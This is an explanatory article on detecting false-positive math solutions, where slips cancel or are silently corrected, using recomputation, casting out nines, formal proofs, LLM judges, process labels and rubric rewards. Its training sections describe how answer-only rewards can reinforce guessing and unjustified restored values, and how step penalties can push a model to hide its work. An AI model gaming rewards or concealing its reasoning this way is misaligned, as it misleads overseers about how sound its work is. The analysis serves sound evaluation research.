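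Even a much better checker would approve some flawed derivations as attempts accumulate. If it wrongly approved 10% of them and a problem had ten flawed solutions with right answers, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 65%, assuming independent mistakes. The share of right answers with approved derivations doesn't grow this way with more attempts. Taşaltı and colleagues found a share of 61.6% for the older models and 94.8% for the newer ones, though both figures depend on the same checker.

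## Checking the written steps, in grading and in training

The derivation "7 × 8 = 54, 54 + 4 = 60" reaches the right answer, so checking only the final answer can't reveal its two errors, but anyone who recomputes each line will find both in seconds. Longer derivations need a more systematic check that establishes where the errors are and how each one affects the answer.

### A procedure for checking steps

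A checker can work through a derivation like this:

1. List every equality, with its operation, its inputs and the result the model wrote.
2. Recompute each result from those inputs, even if the inputs are wrong.
3. Trace each input to the problem or to an earlier line, and note any number that has no source.
4. Keep one slip at a time, do everything else correctly, and see whether the answer changes. Then do the same with combinations of slips.

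Suppose a school buys 24 boxes of 15 pencils and 18 boxes of 12 pens, and shares everything equally among 9 classes. A model writes "24 × 15 = 350", "18 × 12 = 226", "350 + 226 = 576" and "576 ÷ 9 = 64". Every number it uses as an input comes from the problem or an earlier line. Recomputing each line shows that the first two are false, since the products are 360 and 216, and the last two are true. The first product is 10 too low and the second is 10 too high, so the errors cancel in the sum and the final answer of 64 is correct.

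| Slips kept | Total | Items per class |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 360 + 216 = 576 | 64 |
| First only | 350 + 216 = 566 | 62.9 |
| Second only | 360 + 226 = 586 | 65.1 |
| Both | 350 + 226 = 576 | 64 |

Either slip alone gives a wrong answer, but both together give the right one, so they are compensating errors. Testing slips in pairs isn't always enough, because slips of +3, −1 and −2 in a sum cancel only when all three are present.

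Tracing each step's inputs catches errors that recomputing the step misses. If a model writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then "56 + 4 = 60", only the first line is false. But 56 appears nowhere earlier, so the model must have corrected the product without saying so.

It also helps to correct one number wherever it appears and check the lines again. In the opening case, changing 54 to 56 leaves no false line, because 56 + 4 is 60, so a single misprinted number could explain the derivation. In the school example, changing 350 to 360 makes the third line false, because 360 + 226 isn't 576, so a single misprint couldn't explain it.

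None of this catches a true equality that doesn't fit the problem. A model that adds 24 and 15 instead of multiplying them can correctly write "24 + 15 = 39". To find that error, the checker has to understand the problem.

### Reference values and first errors

Comparing each value with a reference solution, a common shortcut, misses the restoring step. In the opening case, 54 differs from the reference and 60 matches it, so the comparison finds one error but doesn't explain how the derivation still reached the right answer.

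Mang and colleagues print a reflection problem whose forward check is a real example. Each round should send (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y).

| Point | Model wrote | Right value | Follows from the previous point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | (−7, −1) | (−7, −1) | yes |
| Third | (7, 1) | (7, 3) | no |
| Fourth | (−7, −1) | (−7, −1) | no |
| Fifth | (7, 3) | (7, 3) | yes |

From (7, 1), the next point should be (−7, 1). The model wrote (−7, −1), which is the right value but doesn't follow from the line before it. The published analysis of this solution identifies the slip at the third point but doesn't mention the fourth, so its readers can't tell how the model got back to the right values.

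Marking only the first error has the same effect. VtG and PRM800K, two datasets used in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, label each wrong solution this way. Stopping there avoids having to decide whether a later line such as "54 + 4 = 58" counts as an error when its addition is right. But "7 × 8 = 54" gets the same label whether the next line is "54 + 4 = 58" or "54 + 4 = 60", so the labels can't show which derivations contain a second error that cancels the first.

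### Recomputing by program

A program can recompute thousands of equalities with almost no compute, and it will flag both lines of the opening case. For rounded values, a check for exact equality would reject "1/3 = 0.33", but a fixed tolerance would let small errors through. A better rule is to accept a decimal only if it is the true value rounded to the number of places shown. Then 0.33 passes and 0.34 fails, as does 3.31758 for ∛4 + ∛2 + 1.

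The program can't determine whether an operation was the right one to use, or how the model arrived at a true line such as "16/64 = 1/4".

### Casting out nines

Casting out nines is an old way to check arithmetic by hand. It replaces each number with its remainder on division by 9, which equals the remainder of its digit sum. The product 7 × 8 has remainder 2 and 54 has remainder 0, so "7 × 8 = 54" fails. In "54 + 4 = 60", the left side has remainder 4 and the right side 6, so this line fails too.

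The check has to cover each line separately. Both 7 × 8 + 4 and 60 have remainder 6, so checking only the problem and the final answer finds nothing wrong.

An error passes the check if it changes the result by a multiple of 9, as about 1 in 9 random errors do. Some common mistakes always pass, such as swapping two digits (65 for 56) or adding a zero (560 for 56). Forgetting to carry a 1 changes the result by a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 9, so the check always catches it. Also checking remainders on division by 11 catches swaps of neighbouring digits and lowers the share of random errors that pass to about 1 in 99.

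Casting out nines misses an error when its size is a multiple of 9. Two errors that cancel in a sum have the same size, so the check either catches both or misses both. It misses both in about 1 in 9 of these pairs, compared with 1 in 81 if the errors were unrelated.

### Formal proof

When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from definitions and earlier results. The program would reject a proof that relied on 7 × 8 being 54. Wang and colleagues point out that formal proofs avoid false positives, but that translating ordinary mathematics into a formal system remains difficult.

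Translation can also introduce an error, because the program can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. A formal proof can support the answer, but it doesn't show that the derivation that came with it is correct. For example, a model could write the two flawed lines in prose and then give a valid formal proof that 7 × 8 + 4 = 60.

### Credit for steps that lead to a right value

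*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) grades physics solutions against a graph in which each node is a formula from a reference solution, with arrows to the formulas that depend on it. A program extracts the formulas from a model's solution and looks for equivalents in the graph. To compare two equations, it assigns random values to all the variables except one, solves both equations for the remaining one, and repeats this several times.

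Each match also earns credit for every formula that leads to it. If F is the set of reference formulas, M the set that the model matched and Anc(M) the set of formulas that lead to those, the score is

|M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|.

The reasoning is that nobody could reach a later formula without the earlier ones, even if they didn't write them down. This is fair to a model that skips obvious steps, but it fails when a model returns to a correct value after an error. In the opening case, the reference values are 56 and 60. The model matches 60, so it also gets credit for 56 and scores 2 out of 2.

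The score can't detect any flaw in a solution whose final answers are all right. Zhao and colleagues require every formula in the graph to lead to a final answer, so matching all the final answers always gives 100%. The score is useful for giving partial credit to wrong solutions. For example, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort averaged 54% on this score but got only 29% of final answers right.

One of their published problems has an error in the reference solution itself. It gives an electric field of strength Ae^(−br)/r, pointing away from the origin, and asks for the charge density and the total charge. The density is proportional to the field's divergence, a measure of how much the field spreads out from each point. The solution correctly works out the divergence as

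Ae^(−br)/r² − Abe^(−br)/r.

The next formula replaces this with −Abe^(−br)/r² plus a point charge term at the origin, which is the divergence of a different field, Ae^(−br)/r². The units given for A fit the second field, so the problem statement probably lost an exponent. The solution used the misprinted field for several lines and then switched to the density for the intended one.

The total charge is zero for both fields, because each dies away so quickly that no flux passes through a very large sphere around the origin. The final answer is therefore right despite the step that doesn't follow. All 23 other formulas in the graph lead to this answer, so a model that matched only "Q = 0" would get full marks, including credit for a density that is wrong for the field as printed.

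To test the method, Zhao and colleagues had experts mark DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The graph score reached 0.346, compared with 0.294 for a language model that only marked each solution right or wrong. That is a small difference for 70 problems. DeepSeek-V3 got only 23% of the benchmark's final answers right, so most of the 70 solutions were probably wrong, and the test shows little about how the method scores right ones.

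| Check | "7 × 8 = 54" | "54 + 4 = 60" | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference values | flagged | accepted | right values that don't follow |
| First error only | flagged | not examined | anything after the first error |
| Recomputing by program | flagged | flagged | true equalities that don't fit the problem |
| Casting out nines | flagged | flagged | the same, and slips that are multiples of 9 |
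| Formal proof | rejected | rejected | a mistranslated problem, or slips in the prose |
| Graph score of Zhao and colleagues | credited as 56 | accepted | any flaw if all final answers are right |
| Language model as judge | varies | varies | depends on the model and its instructions |

### How well language models judge derivations

Unlike a calculator, a language model can read prose, follow an unusual method and detect when a true equality doesn't fit the problem, but it is hard to know when to trust its verdict.

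Wang and colleagues tested how well three models detect false positives in 453 solutions that people had also checked. Each model had to output only "True" or "False". They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are false positives with the share of false positives that the model flags. The open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B, struggled, and GPT-4o's result was also unsatisfactory.

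This was a poor test for cancelling slips. The judges were prompted to disregard minor errors that "do not affect the validity of the final answer", which could describe any pair of slips that cancel. The human annotators had similar freedom. A judge that noticed both errors in the opening case could approve the solution and still agree with the human label.

Mang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro more detailed instructions that explicitly mentioned double errors that cancel, and report an F1 score of 0.90. That score measures how well Gemini recognised sound solutions. The F1 score for recognising flawed solutions, calculated from the same table, is 0.85. Gemini found 97% of the solutions that experts considered flawed, but the experts considered 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged (24%) sound. These figures cover flaws of all kinds, so they don't show how many cancelling errors Gemini found.

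Locating an error is harder than deciding whether there is one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* asked six models to identify the first wrong step in 1,002 solutions to school word problems (VtG) and 2,077 solutions to competition problems (PRM800K). The table shows how often four of the models were right, with and without a reference solution.

| Model | Word problems | With reference | Competition problems | With reference |
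|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 24% | 40% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% | 30% | 22% | 29% |
| Random choice of step | 18% | – | 10% | – |

A reference solution usually helped, but even the best model missed half of the errors in solutions to the competition problems. A model's success at solving a problem was only weakly related to its success at finding the error in someone else's solution. How closely the reference matched the solution being checked mattered more, and most models did better still when they first rewrote the reference to follow the same method.

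Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But every solution in the test had a wrong answer, which was a clue that it contained an error. That clue would be missing if the errors cancelled, because the answer would be right.

#### When a model checks its own flawed explanation

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of several newer models to answer a question correctly but justify the answer with wrong reasoning. Their example is the answer 4 for 2 + 2, with the explanation that two and two make five because of a carried unit. They then asked the same model whether the answer was right and the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

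Mancoridis and Hitzig counted a yes as agreement between the two tasks. Random answers would agree half the time, so they rescaled the results to make 0 mean chance and 1 mean perfect agreement. The average was 0.58, or about 79% agreement before rescaling. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 0.33 and GPT-5 −0.05, which is no better than chance.

These scores don't show that GPT-4o is a much better checker than GPT-5. Nobody confirmed that the explanations were wrong. If GPT-5 had trouble writing a bad explanation on purpose, it might have been right to answer no. A model that always answers yes would also score 1.00 without checking anything, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate a tendency to answer yes from real consistency.

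A related test asked for right answers with incomplete explanations, and average agreement there was −0.08. This matters for grading because false positives contain missing steps much more often than slips. The same study also gives a reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of accuracy. Models that were more consistent overall tended to reproduce more of a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes, although within a single model consistency didn't predict which topics would cause mistakes.

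The most direct evidence on slips still comes from Taşaltı and colleagues, whose checkers approved nearly all the solutions in which one number had been changed. So for arithmetic, it makes sense to have a program recompute the equalities and to use the judge to decide whether they fit the problem.

### What a final-answer reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a solution's influence depends on how its reward compares with the model's average reward on that problem. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.6. A right answer is then 0.4 above average, which makes similar solutions more likely, and a wrong answer is 0.6 below average, which makes solutions like it less likely.

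A solution in which two slips cancel gets the same +0.4 as a sound one. But the same slips usually lead to wrong answers. In the earlier example of a sum with 20 steps and a 1% chance of a slip at each, slips cancelled in only about 1 in 200 of the derivations that contained any. The average effect of having a slip is therefore

(1/200) × 0.4 + (199/200) × (−0.6) ≈ −0.6.

Training occasionally rewards a pair of errors that cancel, but it strongly discourages the individual errors. An absorbed error never changes the answer, so the reward does not discourage it.

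| What the derivation contains | Chance of a right answer | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 100% | +0.4 |
| A slip in a sum | 0.5% | −0.6 |
| A slip that the model silently recovers from 60% of the time | 60% | 0 |
| An absorbed error | 100% | +0.4 |

The third row matters if a model has access to the answer without deriving it. The more often the model can restore the right value after a slip, the less it is penalized for the slip, and the weaker its incentive to write steps that lead to the answer.

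Varied problems reduce the damage from absorbed errors. A model that often gets the sign of x wrong loses no reward for it when the question asks for |x|, but each such error loses the whole reward when the question asks for x. Similarly, leaving the ½ out of a triangle's area twice gives the right height, but the same habit gives a wrong answer when a problem asks for the area. Absorbed errors are most likely to survive training if the model makes them only where they don't affect the final answer, or if most training problems have the same answer format.

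Hard problems create a stronger incentive for flawed methods. Suppose a sound derivation takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. The model then reaches the right answer in about 21% of attempts. If guessing a pattern from small cases works in 40% of attempts, a reward based only on the answer favours guessing. Guessing is a larger problem than errors that cancel, because it succeeds often enough for training to reinforce it.

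Training that only imitates selected solutions has a similar weakness. Developers often generate many solutions, keep those with right answers and train the model on them. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives among the kept solutions teach the model the answers more than the reasoning, and that repeating the process keeps adding false positives. They didn't measure the effect on a trained model.

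### Step labels based on later success

A process reward model scores each step of a derivation instead of only the answer. Because labelling steps by hand is slow, some developers estimate the labels. They take a derivation up to a given step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often the model reaches the right answer. Wang and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as an example and warn that such labels also depend on final answers.

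In the opening case, this method can reverse the labels. Suppose the model always calculates correctly from the last number it wrote.

| Last step written | Does it follow from its inputs? | Finished solutions with the right answer | Estimated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 54 | no | 0% | bad |
| 54 + 4 = 58 | yes | 0% | bad |
| 54 + 4 = 60 | no | 100% | good |

The correct addition gets a bad label and the false one gets a good label. An absorbed error also gets a good label, since every correct continuation still ends in the right answer.

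If steps are scored by how often the model goes on to reach the right answer, even "7 × 8 = 54" may look like a good step, because the model can recover from it. The two strongest models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from inserted errors more than 99% of the time, so a wrong step could score almost as high as a right one. Wrong steps can also pass with weaker models if the threshold is low. If a model recovers in 10% of attempts and a step needs only one success in eight attempts to be labeled good, a wrong step passes 57% of the time.

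These labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer. This helps decide which partial solution to continue, but it doesn't show whether the step is right.

### Rewarding solutions by rubric

Mang and colleagues tried to reward sound derivations directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to work for any valid method and list specific things to check. In their sample rubric, for a proof that four points form a square, a solution gets 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for calculating the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them.

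Gemini then used the rubrics to score solutions. When the researchers checked 1,320 of these scores by hand, they found 12 too high and 7 too low. They used the scores to train a small model, the Rubric Reward Model, which takes a problem, its rubric and a solution and outputs a score from 0 to 10. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with this score as its reward, and compared it with a model trained in the same way except that its reward depended only on the final answer.

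The Rubric Reward Model detected false positives with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small language model given a list of flaws to look for and 0.38 for a general process reward model. Almost all solutions that the rubric model scored 0 were false positives, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks.

| Measure | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a verified solution in 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
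| Further problems with right answers but no verified solution | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

The gain in verified solutions is large, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Gemini wrote the rubrics, produced the training scores and verified the final solutions, so it might have favoured the model trained on its own criteria. But the human labels show that Gemini wrongly approved 1 of 153 flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the baseline, so its mistakes would, if anything, have helped the baseline.

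The same labels suggest a smaller improvement in typical solutions, though. Experts found flaws in 33% of the rubric-trained model's solutions and 38% of the baseline's, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose these solutions, so the comparison is rough. A problem counts toward the verified score if the model produces just one good solution, so the score can rise much more than the share of flawed solutions falls.

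#### More harmless slips

Outcome irrelevance, the category that includes cancelling and absorbed errors, rose by 76%. Mang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to longer derivations. If the chance of a slip at each step stays the same, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the slips and makes cancelling pairs about four times as common. The rubric-trained model also solved more problems, so it had more right answers in which a harmless slip could appear.

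The reflection example fits this explanation. The rubric-trained model wrote it, and both errors are in the extra check. The baseline's solution, which undid two rounds instead of six, has no such check.

It is unclear whether rubric training reduces numerical coincidences, such as getting 1/4 from 16/64 by crossing out the 6s. The researchers give no figure for these errors in their discussion, and their rubrics address them only indirectly, by requiring the steps to form a coherent argument. Grading with a rubric might catch an invalid method that happens to give the right number, but only if the model writes the method down.

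The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics themselves, because the researchers didn't compare them with direct scoring by Gemini. They estimated that direct scoring would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one, and they list the missing comparison as a limitation.

### Whether to penalise harmless slips

The main argument for penalising a harmless slip is that the same slip may lead to a wrong answer on another question. For example, a sign error that has no effect when the question asks for |x| can matter when it asks for x. People also use intermediate results. An engineer who consults a derivation for the final load may also take a beam length from the third line, where it is wrong.

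The main argument for ignoring such slips is that penalizing them can encourage a model to write less. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, it will flag about 10% of sound derivations with 10 steps and 39% of those with 50. A model can avoid these penalties by skipping steps or leaving out its final check, which makes real errors harder to find. As a judge, Gemini flagged 17% of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' experts considered sound.

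Recomputing equalities with a program largely avoids this problem, because exact arithmetic produces few false alarms. A small deduction for each confirmed slip is then reasonable, as long as the model doesn't lose marks for mistakes it openly corrects. The model would also have to lose marks for missing steps, or it could still gain by hiding its work.

The size of the deduction should depend on whether it is for grading or training. In grading, compensating errors deserve a larger deduction than a slip in an unused line, because the answer is right only through a second mistake. In training, the final-answer reward already discourages slips that rarely cancel, so penalizing them further adds little. The penalty matters more for absorbed errors and for values that the model restores without justification, because the final-answer reward does little or nothing to discourage either.
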